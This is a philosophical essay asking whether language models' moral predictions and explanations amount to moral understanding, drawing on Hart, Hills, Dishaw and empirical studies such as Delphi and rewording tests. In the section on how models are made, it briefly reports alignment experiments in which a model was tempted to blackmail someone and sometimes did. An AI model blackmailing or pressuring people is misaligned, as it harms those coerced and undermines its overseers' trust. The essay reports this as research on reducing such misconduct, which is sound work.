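# Does predicting moral reactions and discussing morality amount to moral understanding?

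## What it would be to understand morality, and what language models do

Moral understanding is a grasp of moral matters, usually of why an act is right or wrong and not just that it is. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists in. Some think it is an ability to explain, others a readiness to treat wrongness as a reason, and others motivation or feeling. The disagreement used to concern only people, but it now extends to language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further, often on human ratings of their answers. These models discuss moral questions fluently, but it is not obvious whether that fluency amounts to moral understanding.

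A customer with poor sight buys something for 3 and hands over a 50 note, believing it is a 5. Only the shop assistant notices. The assistant could give change for a 5 and keep the extra 45.

Four people hear about this:

- **A** can predict how others will react. Most will condemn an assistant who keeps the money, and they will condemn it more harshly once they learn about the customer's eyesight.
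- **B** can do that and can also explain why keeping the money is wrong: the customer never agreed to part with it, and the assistant would profit from a mistake that the customer is badly placed to catch. B carries the reason over to changed cases. If the customer knows it is a 50 and says to keep the change, the objection disappears. If the customer sees perfectly well but has a screaming toddler to deal with, it stays.
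- **C** does all this and concludes that the assistant should give the money back. C would conclude the same behind the counter.
- **D** reaches C's conclusion and is also moved by it. Behind the counter, D would want to hand the 45 back.

A seems the weakest candidate for moral understanding, though A's skill is roughly what researchers first looked for in machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the early work as a prediction problem, with models tested on whether they could reproduce human moral judgements. Most philosophers would start with B. Dishaw (2024) points out in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that recent writers mostly assume that understanding morality means understanding why some moral claim is true. Dishaw thinks this leaves out what C adds. Others would require what D has, or the right emotions as well.

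Kant gave an earlier version of this case, comparing two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, adds a shopkeeper with perfectly good motives who gives the right change only because someone said it was right. This shopkeeper has D's motivation without B's explanation, so the four respondents are not stages that everyone must pass through in order. A customer counting the change could not tell the three shopkeepers apart.

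### Knowing that, knowing why and understanding why

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a young boy whose house has burned down. The fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. Because the boy believes this on good authority, he knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why it burned down.

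*Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, by Grimm, pairs the fire example with a moral one from Hills. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that someone learns from a reliable authority that it is wrong and that the reason is the suffering of farmed animals. Asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, this person might have no answer. On Hills's view, they lack a set of abilities that includes giving the explanation in their own words and reaching correct conclusions about similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) makes a similar point with a non-moral example, a mechanic who understands engines and can make sense of one he has never seen before.

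Some philosophers deny that understanding is more than knowledge. Grimm defends the older view that to understand an event is to know its cause, and argues that a person can know a cause either by assenting to a sentence that names it or by seeing how it brings about the effect. He compares this to arithmetic, where a person can accept from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and even accept on someone's word that this is a necessary truth, without seeing that the sum could not come out otherwise. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, goes further and identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong. Sliwa considers the abilities Hills describes too narrow, partly because they leave out what people learn from their own experience.

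Grimm's proposal relocates the gap between the boy and the fire chief, but the boy still lacks something the chief has. For language models, that gap matters more than what we call it. Explanations are as easy to find in print as verdicts, so a system that can reproduce "it is wrong because the customer made a mistake" may be in the boy's position. Changing the details of the case tests this better than using the original case.

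### External and internal grasp

A and C differ in how they use morality, as well as in how much they can explain. A can describe and predict how people make moral judgements without using those judgements to decide what to do. We can call this an external grasp of morality. C has an internal grasp, which means using moral considerations as reasons when deciding and judging.

The contrast comes from the philosophy of law, where H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) distinguished people who accept a rule and guide themselves by it from observers who merely study it. In Shapiro's example from *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, saying "You ought to take off your hat in Church" normally expresses acceptance of the rule, while a visiting anthropologist could say that Episcopalians have a rule about hats without accepting it.

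Shapiro also points out that an insider can lack Hart's "internal" point of view, although the term is commonly misread as meaning simply the insider's view. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who lives under the law and studies it only to avoid its penalties. The bad man is an insider, but his point of view is external because he does not accept the rules as standards. A swindler who expertly reads his victims' consciences would be in the same position with respect to morality. An external grasp can also be deep. An observer may attend closely to what participants believe and how they see their own rules, as Hart did when he theorised about law.

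Hart's notion of accepting a rule does not fit morality neatly, because a person can accept a rule in his sense for nearly any reason. A judge, for example, may apply the law just to collect a salary. An assistant who adopts honesty as a standard because dishonest assistants get sacked would accept the rule in Hart's sense, but would also be like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest out of self-interest. Philosophers dispute whether an internal grasp of morality takes more than this, including whether it requires moral motivation.

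"Internal" has two other uses that could be confused with this one. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* defines motivational internalism as the claim that moral judgements are necessarily connected to motivation to act. Many internalists restrict the claim to rational people. Externalists think the connection can fail, and they point to the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as apparently rational and strong-willed, yet indifferent to the moral judgements he seemingly makes. An externalist can credit C with an internal grasp.

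Computer scientists call the numerical activity between a model's input and output text its internals. Finding something there that tracks honesty would not show that the model has a participant's standpoint, because a machine that only predicted people's reactions to dishonesty would also need to track honesty.

B is hard to place because B has correctly explained what is wrong but has not yet used that explanation to decide anything. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who stops at that point. He plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise its price steeply. He grants that this would be wrong because nobody could justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the drug. But this doesn't move him, because he believes he should do whatever makes the most money.

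The manager never concludes that he shouldn't raise the price, and Dishaw counts this as a failure to grasp what follows from the act's being wrong. The obvious objection is that the manager understands perfectly well and doesn't care. Dishaw answers with a variant in which the manager does conclude that he should leave the price alone, but raises it anyway because the profit is too tempting. His only failing in the variant is one of motivation, unlike in the original story. If this is right, the difference between B and C is one of understanding, but the difference between C and D need not be.

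Someone could object that the manager doesn't even understand why the price rise is wrong, since part of being wrong is that there is reason not to do it. Dishaw thinks this asks too much. Someone who doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors can still understand why Zoe became one, if she was drawn by good pay and the chance to help people. In the same way, the price rise is wrong because of how it treats the patients, and the fact that wrongness gives people a reason to refrain is not part of that explanation.

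The reply seems sound about the explanation. But Dishaw's claim that the manager has missed something needs a further premise, that wrongness gives everyone a reason regardless of what they want. A philosopher who thinks a person's reasons depend on their desires would say the manager has missed nothing.

### How a language model is made

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does some task well. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the task that gives language models their name, which is to assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. To write, the model adds a probable token, takes the longer text as its new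 input, and repeats. The training text often contains trillions of words from websites, books and articles, so it includes a great deal of moral discussion, from philosophy to forum arguments. Training on this text produces a system that continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

A second stage turns the network into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then have people rank its answers and adjust it to produce more answers like those ranked highly. They typically aim for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Some developers also train on written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a new version of its principles in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses them both to produce artificial training text and to rank responses.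 Anthropic wants Claude to have good values, which *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes as "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with practical wisdom. Achieving this would make Claude a D. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

Training a model on reasons seems to have effects that training it on right answers lacks. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, describes experiments with fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone. Researchers first trained an older Claude model on examples of resisting very similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the same examples to include deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a far smaller set of conversations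 in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

That last result is the most striking, because advising a troubled user looks nothing like the test. Anthropic hypothesizes that the advice data taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The percentages are consistent with both this and a second explanation, that the data may have given the model a clearer picture of the character it should present. A model that portrays a conscientious character will behave conscientiously in many settings. Anthropic offers something close to this second explanation as a reason why training on the principles works.

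### Why good moral talk could have more than one cause

Suppose a model is given the story of the 50 note and answers that the assistant should return the money, because the customer was mistaken and could not easily have known. This answer could have several explanations. Shopkeepers and wrong change have been in ethics books since Kant, so the model may be reworking passages from its training data. It may have learned a crude pattern, for example that stories in which someone gains from a disabled person's error tend to end in condemnation. It may have been trained toward a conscientious tone because human raters preferred it. It may predict very accurately how people judge and write what they would approve of, which is A's skill put into B's words. Or it may identify the customer's mistake and lack of consent, and derive the verdict from them.

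*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses what other researchers have named the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text. The model's stated reasons are a poor guide. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) analyzed 13 models and found that some gave high-minded justifications for choices that reflected a much cruder level of moral reasoning.

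How a language model was trained does not settle whether it understands morality. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict words does nothing but predict words. This inference leaves out the later training, and the goal that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. A network trained only to predict text may, for example, come to solve mathematical problems. For the same reason, enthusiasts cannot conclude that a model has care and good judgement just because it was trained towards them.

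The remaining approach is to study the finished model. Researchers can write new cases that differ in one morally relevant detail, so that a model relying on memory or crude regularities would give the wrong answer. They can also alter the model's internal activity and observe how its behavior changes. Millière and Buckner cite work on grammar in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, and the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been using the information rather than merely containing it.

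### Agency, responsibility and moral status

Moral understanding is easy to confuse with other things people want to know about language models. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence, moral agency and moral status. Moral competence is roughly the capacity to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations and judge accordingly. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. Moral status concerns whether a being can itself be harmed or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

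Moral status, moral understanding and moral responsibility do not always go together. A newborn baby has moral status but understands nothing about right and wrong. A bright eight-year-old may understand exactly why the assistant should return the money, but we would still hold the child less responsible than an adult for keeping it. On Dishaw's account, the hedge fund manager has a gap in his moral understanding, but few people would excuse him for it.

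Definitions can blur the distinction between moral understanding and responsibility. Freire and colleagues note that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current language models do not have it. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it makes responsibility part of competence by definition and leaves open whether a model can grasp why keeping the 45 is wrong. Conversely, a model that gave B's explanation flawlessly and for the right reasons would not thereby be a fit target for blame or a being with interests of its own. Askell and Carlsmith, who want Claude to be a good and wise agent, say they are uncertain whether it has any moral status.

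## Predicting moral reactions from the outside

In the story of the 50 note, A can predict how people will react to an assistant who keeps the money. Legal philosophers argued about this kind of skill long before machines had it. As Shapiro recounts, John Austin held that a statement of legal obligation is a prediction that a threatened punishment will follow disobedience. On that view, "the assistant must give the money back" is a prediction that an assistant who keeps it will be punished.

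### Hart's observer

H. L. A. Hart wrote *The Concept of Law* partly to show what such theories leave out. He imagines an observer who watches a community from outside, does not accept its rules, and records only how people behave. The observer notices that certain acts tend to bring criticism or punishment, and learns to predict these hostile reactions quite well. Hart compares this observer to someone who has watched a traffic signal for a while and can say that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. To that person, the red light is a sign of what drivers will do, as dark clouds are a sign of rain.

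For the drivers, though, the red light is a signal to stop, and Hart thinks the observer misses this whole side of their lives. The observer treats a broken rule as a sign that hostility will follow, while people who accept the rule treat the breach as a reason for hostility.

The shop story shows the difference because only the assistant notices the mistake. If the assistant quietly pockets the money, there will be no reaction to predict. A can still say that people would be angry if they knew, but the assistant has to decide what to do with the money, and that prediction doesn't settle it.

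Shapiro explains that Hart's complaint applies only to an "extreme" external observer, who records what people do and ignores what they believe. A better-informed observer could also report that drivers take the red light as a reason to stop. A language model is more like this second observer, because its training text includes what people say red lights are for and how guilty they feel after running one. The model therefore has plenty of information about what the extreme observer misses, but it is an open question whether it does anything with that information besides describe and predict.

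Hart also thought that outside observers depend on people who accept the rules. As Shapiro explains, Hart held that every member of a group could accept its rules, but that they could not all be outside observers. Unless at least the officials accept the law, the group has no legal system to observe.

### "Good" in inverted commas

A similar dependence shows up in the meaning of moral words. R. M. Hare pointed out that a person can call something "good" and mean only that people conventionally call it good, which he called the inverted-commas sense of the word. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, describes such a statement as effectively a sociological claim. Someone who says "keeping the money is wrong" in this sense is reporting that people conventionally call it wrong.

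Lenman allows that someone who uses moral words only in this inverted-commas sense might interpret a society's moral code better than the people who live by it, just as an atheist might interpret Scripture better than believers do. That makes inverted-commas judgements hard to detect. Even when a language model disagrees with a user about a moral question and turns out to be right, it may still be reporting what the user's own code implies.

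Lenman argues that people could not all use "good" in the inverted-commas sense, to mean only that others consider something good. Suppose Ann says that honesty is good, meaning that her neighbours consider it good. If her neighbours use the word the same way, they mean only that their own neighbours consider it good, and so on without end. Nobody in the chain thinks anything about honesty itself. Lenman concludes that the inverted-commas sense depends on a stronger one, in which at least some people use "good" to make a judgement of their own.

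The argument is about meaning, so it is compatible with a town punishing queue-jumpers for years because each resident expects the others to be angry. But the residents would have to expect, or at least pretend to expect, actual anger about queue-jumping, and not just further expectations.

I think the regress is a good argument against the idea that moral judgement is just matching the consensus. It does not show whether language models make real moral judgements. One speaker can use moral words only in inverted commas, to report what others consider right or wrong, as long as other people use those words to make judgements of their own. A language model could be such a speaker, because it is trained on trillions of words of human writing.

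Lenman also imagines scientists of a species that never eats, who are as detached about food as the indifferent moral scientists he describes elsewhere in the paper are about morality. They study a property that happens to belong to exactly the foods humans find delicious. Their results would excite our chefs, but Lenman denies that the scientists are studying deliciousness, since they have no such concept. Similarly, a machine could pick out exactly the acts that are wrong without having the concept of wrongness. This comparison is weaker than the regress argument because it assumes that wrongness depends on our responses roughly as deliciousness does, which many philosophers would deny.

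### Predicting the answers to sums

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting people's moral verdicts, even perfectly, is not moral competence. They use an analogy from arithmetic. Some people believe that division always makes numbers smaller, so when asked for 8 divided by a half, they may well answer 4 instead of 16. A system that perfectly predicted their answers would also give 4, so perfect prediction is not mathematical competence.

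Philosophers who tie morality to human reactions usually mean the reactions of people who are informed, calm and impartial, and few mean the reactions a survey would find on a given day. Someone might argue that morality, unlike arithmetic, has no answer key, so a perfect predictor of condemnation makes no moral mistakes. This argument assumes that what people actually condemn settles what is wrong. On that assumption, a perfect predictor of opinion in a slave-owning town would have been right to approve of slavery.

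The analogy shows that predicting answers is not the same as competence, but it doesn't rule out that the predictor is also competent. For example, a teacher who can tell which pupils will answer 4 can almost certainly divide by a half.

### Whether good prediction requires a grasp of reasons

One could reply on A's behalf that there are far too many possible situations for anyone to memorise the usual reaction to each. To predict reactions to new ones, A may have to work out what people are reacting to. For example, people will stop condemning the assistant if the customer says to keep the change, and A can reliably predict this only by tracking whether the customer agreed to give up the money. By the time A's predictions are very good, A may know everything in B's explanation.

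I think the reply shows that prediction need not be shallow, but it doesn't show that A has an internal grasp of morality. A could have a detailed model of other people's reasons that plays no part in A's own decisions, as Hart's better-informed observer does.

The first of two questions about a system that predicts well is whether it tracks people's reasons or only things that usually accompany them, such as unpleasant words. A system that tracks reasons should change its prediction when a small change in wording changes the moral reason, and keep it when a large change in wording does not.

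The other question is whether the system uses those reasons for anything except prediction. One way to test this is to ask the system separately for its prediction and its own verdict. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does this with stories in which someone has to decide whether to report a wrongdoer. The stories vary in how serious the offence is and how close the two people are. The researchers ask models what would be morally right, what a person would actually do, and what they themselves would decide.

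If a model's answers to these questions differed, its moral verdicts could not simply be forecasts of what people do. But the model could still be predicting something else, such as which answer the human raters in its training would have liked best. Ruling that out would take evidence about how the model arrives at its verdicts and whether they affect what it does when carrying out a task.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements of carefully prepared scenarios.

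### Delphi

One of the best-known attempts to build something like A is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released in 2021. Delphi takes a short description of an everyday situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay" (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions, then trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

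The researchers said they aimed to predict people's judgements without endorsing them. They took inspiration from a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's verdicts on many cases and look for the pattern behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes correct the pattern, and Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi alone doesn't complete that step.

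Delphi could adjust its verdicts to some small changes in wording. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples kept out of training, it matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4. These results are now old, since even GPT-4 dates from 2023.

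Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching, but much of the gap between Delphi and the GPT models may come from how well each model knew what kind of answer the data set counts as correct. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some worked examples, which put it ahead of GPT-4 without examples. A handful of examples probably showed GPT-3 what kind of answer was expected, and is very unlikely to have taught it right from wrong. Delphi could have learned what was expected from its more than one million training examples.

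The data set also reflected a rather broad idea of morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, notes that Delphi responded "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" to a Mormon drinking coffee. The first is medical advice, and the second presumably reflects a religious prohibition. Jiang and colleagues included social norms deliberately, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral and conventional rules. That choice is reasonable if the goal is to predict what people will say, but it makes Delphi's score harder to interpret as a measure of anything moral.

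Delphi's mistakes are more informative than its score. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes several from the original research. Delphi predicted that torturing a cat in secret is "cruel", but that torturing a cat "if others don't see it" is "okay". It rated genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Nobody who was following the reasons against genocide would think it okay because it created jobs. Delphi may have learned that creating jobs sounds good, which made its verdict more favourable. A system could work like that and still score 92.8%, because everyday examples rarely combine an atrocity with a desirable side effect.

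The same paper argues that such failures don't discredit the whole idea of learning from crowds. It appeals to the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies when a group votes on a question with a right answer. If each person votes independently and is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. So predicting the majority's answer might be a good way to get easy moral questions right. But ordinary people may be no better than chance on hard ones, in which case the theorem gives no reason to expect the majority to be right.

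Even in the easy cases, the theorem supports only the verdicts. Someone who relied on a version of Delphi without these faults would be like the boy who learns about the faulty wiring from the fire chief. They would have good grounds for believing an act is wrong but might not know why it is wrong.

### Correlation is not agreement

Later studies mostly used general-purpose chatbots and asked them for ratings instead of verdicts. The best-known result is from 2023, when Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with average human ratings. The maximum is 1, so many readers took this to mean that the model judged almost exactly as people do.

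It doesn't mean that. Suppose people rate five acts on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and a model rates the same acts:

| Act | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because each of the model's ratings is half the human rating plus 2. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and it equals 1 for any line that slopes upward. Yet the model is off by 2 points on average, and it rates no act as unethical. It gives the worst act on the list, which people consider extremely unethical, a neutral 0.

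Real models also make errors, though in a different direction. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings of 60 situations by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings from 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

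Exaggeration like this isn't necessarily a serious flaw in a predictor. If a model always rates bad acts too harshly by the same amount, a researcher can correct for it. But one of the models used only nine different ratings across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. A researcher can't correct for this, because any formula applied to a model's ratings will give the same result for two situations the model rated the same, even if people rated them differently.

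An average can also hide disagreement among people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* asked Persian and English speakers about handing an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees. On a scale from 1 (most immoral) to 7, 29.7% of people chose 1, while 33% chose 5 or higher. The share choosing 1 was 40.3% in one language group and 20.3% in the other. ChatGPT gave the act a 2 and Claude Sonnet gave it a 3. Neither rating reflects how sharply people disagree, which is probably the most important thing to know when predicting their reaction.

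A model's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with and what kind of question is asked. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* notes that models' moral ratings correlate well with those of English speakers but less well with judgements from around the world. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and found that the models' agreement with people varied from one experiment to another. All four models are long out of date, but the result is a reason not to treat any one correlation as a general measure of moral judgement.

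### Changing a few words

Dillion's scenarios came from earlier psychology research, so GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of them or similar ones. Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested for this by rewording 30 scenarios, changing only a few words in each but trying to change the meaning a lot. For example, they changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in "Person X worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners."

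They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 to +4. They also asked four models for ratings: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on data from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating after rewording |
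|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The fall in the correlations is large, and it looks worse when the models are compared with a simple baseline. People's ratings of the original scenarios correlate at 0.54 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, so you could reach 0.54 by ignoring the rewording and using the original human ratings as predictions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did no better than this, and the other two models did only somewhat better.

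Some of GPT-4o-mini's individual ratings are surprising. People rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35 and the original 2.60, while GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.81 and 3.86. People and the model both approve when Person X finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its owner. When Person X tries to locate its key instead, people's average rating falls to −0.47, but the model's rises slightly to 3.74. GPT-4o-mini also gave −3.9 to running on the course during a marathon to win, where the original scenario was about taking a shortcut.

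The near-perfect correlations on the original wording are easy to get. In 21 of the original scenarios, ranging from shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage to looking for the briefcase's owner, every average human rating is at least close to 2 points from zero, and most are near 3 or −3. A program that gave +4 to all the good acts and −4 to all the bad ones, without ranking the acts within either group, would correlate with people's ratings at about 0.99. We therefore can't use such obvious cases to distinguish that program from a subtle judge.

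Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. This seems right for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but the evidence for Llama and Centaur is more mixed. Their ratings before and after rewording were more alike than people's, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. A separate analysis did find that rewording affected these two models differently from people.

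People weren't perfectly attentive either. One reworded scenario has Person X helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which sounds as if it could get him killed. People still rated it 1.76 on average, though their ratings varied widely. Many may have read it as helping him across.

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Kilov and colleagues cite 2022 work by Albrecht and others, who got models to reverse their ethical verdicts by rewording scenarios without changing their moral content. A system that tracked reasons should have passed both kinds of test, but these older models could fail either.

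These results don't settle how current models would do, because Schröder and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and earlier, and Centaur, which builds on one of them. A stronger model might well respond to the word "rightfully". If it did, it would pass a fair test of whether it tracks what people react to. The published scenarios would then be much less useful for testing later models, whose training text could include them.

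### The right ranking with different motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (September 2026), Wu and Dreher gave people and models a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. People and models rated the physician's moral character and, on a six-point scale, possible motives: duty, wanting to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards a colleague.

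The five models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. In the main comparison, their average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. Wu and Dreher acknowledge that a correlation based on only four averages is weak evidence. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated the physician who went to the press almost exactly the same as the one who kept quiet.

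More surprisingly, the models and people judged the physician's motives differently. When the physician spoke up, people's ratings of the physician's wish to help others barely changed (−0.01 points), while every model's ratings rose, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People's suspicion that the physician wanted to harm a colleague rose by 0.66 points, while the models showed small changes in both directions. In four of the five models, suspicion of hostility was also less closely related to the rating of the physician's character than it was in people.

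Rescaling the models' ratings would leave most of these differences in place. The study therefore helps test the claim that good prediction requires modelling people's reasons. The models mostly got people's ranking right but gave a noticeably different account of what people see in the physician. At least for this story, they reached similar verdicts in a different way.

It is less clear whether that route was worse. People's suspicion of whistleblowers may be shrewd or unfair. If it is unfair, a model that doesn't share it will predict their reactions less well but may judge whistleblowers better. Wu and Dreher don't claim to know why the models differ. They also caution that their analysis shows how the ratings relate to one another, not how people or models reached a verdict. Stronger models than the ones they tested were available by then.

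Newer models don't automatically match people more closely. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare to measure how strongly models and people favoured each of nine considerations, then combined the differences into a single distance, with 0 for a perfect match. Unlike a correlation, this distance increases when a model has the same preferences as people but holds them too strongly. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 came closest, at 0.6. The newer GPT-4o and o1 models were mostly between 0.9 and 1.0.

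Training may be part of the explanation. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study which found that the steps that turn a raw language model into an assistant make it worse at mimicking people, and that the effect has grown with each generation. The study concerns human behaviour in general, but if the same holds for moral judgement, developers who want a conscientious adviser may be making a worse A.

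If a model's answers start to match human ratings less closely, it may therefore have become worse at identifying what people care about, or it may have stopped copying their mistakes. Similarly, when a pupil learns to divide by a half correctly, their answers become a worse guide to those of classmates who still get it wrong.

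## Explaining why an act is right or wrong

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills proposes that understanding why an act is right or wrong requires being able to explain why and to judge similar cases. A teacher checks for the same kind of ability in arithmetic by asking a pupil how they divided by a half, then setting a slightly different sum. Philosophers have since argued about whether Hills's account requires too much or too little.

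### Six abilities

Take a moral claim *p* and the reason *q* that makes it true. In the shop story, *p* is that keeping the extra 45 is wrong, and *q* is that the customer handed it over by mistake and never agreed to part with it. According to Hills, a person understands why *p* if they judge that *p*, judge that *q* is the reason, and can do six things in the right circumstances:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why *p*. A colleague says that the customer thinks the note is a 5, and the assistant sees why that matters.
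2. Explain why *p* in their own words. The assistant might say that the customer expects to pay 3 and would end up paying 48.
3. Conclude that *p* from *q*. Hearing only that a customer has handed over 45 too much without realising it, the assistant concludes that it would be wrong to keep it.
4. Conclude that *p′* from *q′*, where these are similar to *p* and *q* but not the same. Suppose the assistant makes the mistake instead and hands out 45 too much in change. The shop never agreed to part with the money, so a customer who notices should give it back.
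5. Supply *q* when given *p*. Hearing that it is wrong to keep the money, the assistant points to the customer's mistake and not to the risk of getting caught.
6. Supply *q′* when given *p′*. Suppose the customer knows the note is a 50 and leaves the change as a tip, but the staff have agreed to share all tips. It is still wrong for the assistant to keep everything, now because the colleagues should get their share.

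The claim *p* also has to be true. If keeping the money is wrong, nobody can understand why it is fine, however well they argue for it.

### What memorised talk could fake

Someone who had memorised a great deal of moral talk could fake several of these abilities for the original story. The only outward sign of following an explanation is a suitable response, and "yes, because the customer was mistaken" is easy to produce. Paraphrase is also easy for anyone who has read the same explanation in several versions. And if a reason and a verdict often appear together in print, this person could recall either one when given the other, which is enough to fake the third and fifth abilities.

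The fourth and sixth are harder to fake because they involve new cases. Here is the story again with a few facts changed:

| What changes | May the assistant keep the 45? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | The customer is mistaken and hasn't agreed |
| The customer sees well but has a screaming toddler | No | The same reason |
| The customer knows it is a 50 and says "keep the change" | Yes | The customer has agreed |
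| The customer thinks it is a 5 and says "keep the change" | No | The customer has agreed to give away only 2 |
| The customer knows it is a 50 and says "keep the change", but the staff share tips | Not all of it | The colleagues should get their share |

The fourth row is probably the best test. In most stories, "keep the change" means the money is a gift, so a speaker who relies on familiar wording will say the assistant may keep all 47. If the speaker follows what the customer agreed to, the answer will be that the assistant may keep 2 and must return 45. The last row tests for a different fault, because someone who always explains such cases by saying the customer was mistaken will get the verdict right but the reason wrong.

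Even a perfect score would not show whether someone's grasp of morality is internal or just a very good external one. An observer who shares none of the customers' moral beliefs might give the same answers as someone with all six abilities. Hills's account excludes this observer by requiring that the person judge that *p*, but an examiner who only reads the answers can't check whether they do. Dishaw would add that even someone who sincerely makes the judgement, like his hedge fund manager, may fail to treat it as a reason.

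### Why Hills separates understanding from knowledge

Hills thinks that a person can know why an act is wrong without having these abilities, and the main evidence comes from cases where people take moral claims on trust. We happily accept a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. But if the friend says only that eating them is wrong, it seems odd to adopt the belief without looking into it further. This is puzzling because the friend may well be right, in which case we would gain knowledge.

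Hills's explanation is that the friend's word can pass on knowledge but usually not the six abilities, which people acquire through practice, much as nobody learns to swim just by listening to instructions. Hills finds two simpler explanations inadequate. The first is that there is no moral knowledge to gain, but then we should give up moral judgement altogether, and instead we feel that we should make up our own minds. The second is that reliable moral advisers are hard to identify. That may be true, but the same doubts apply to our own judgement.

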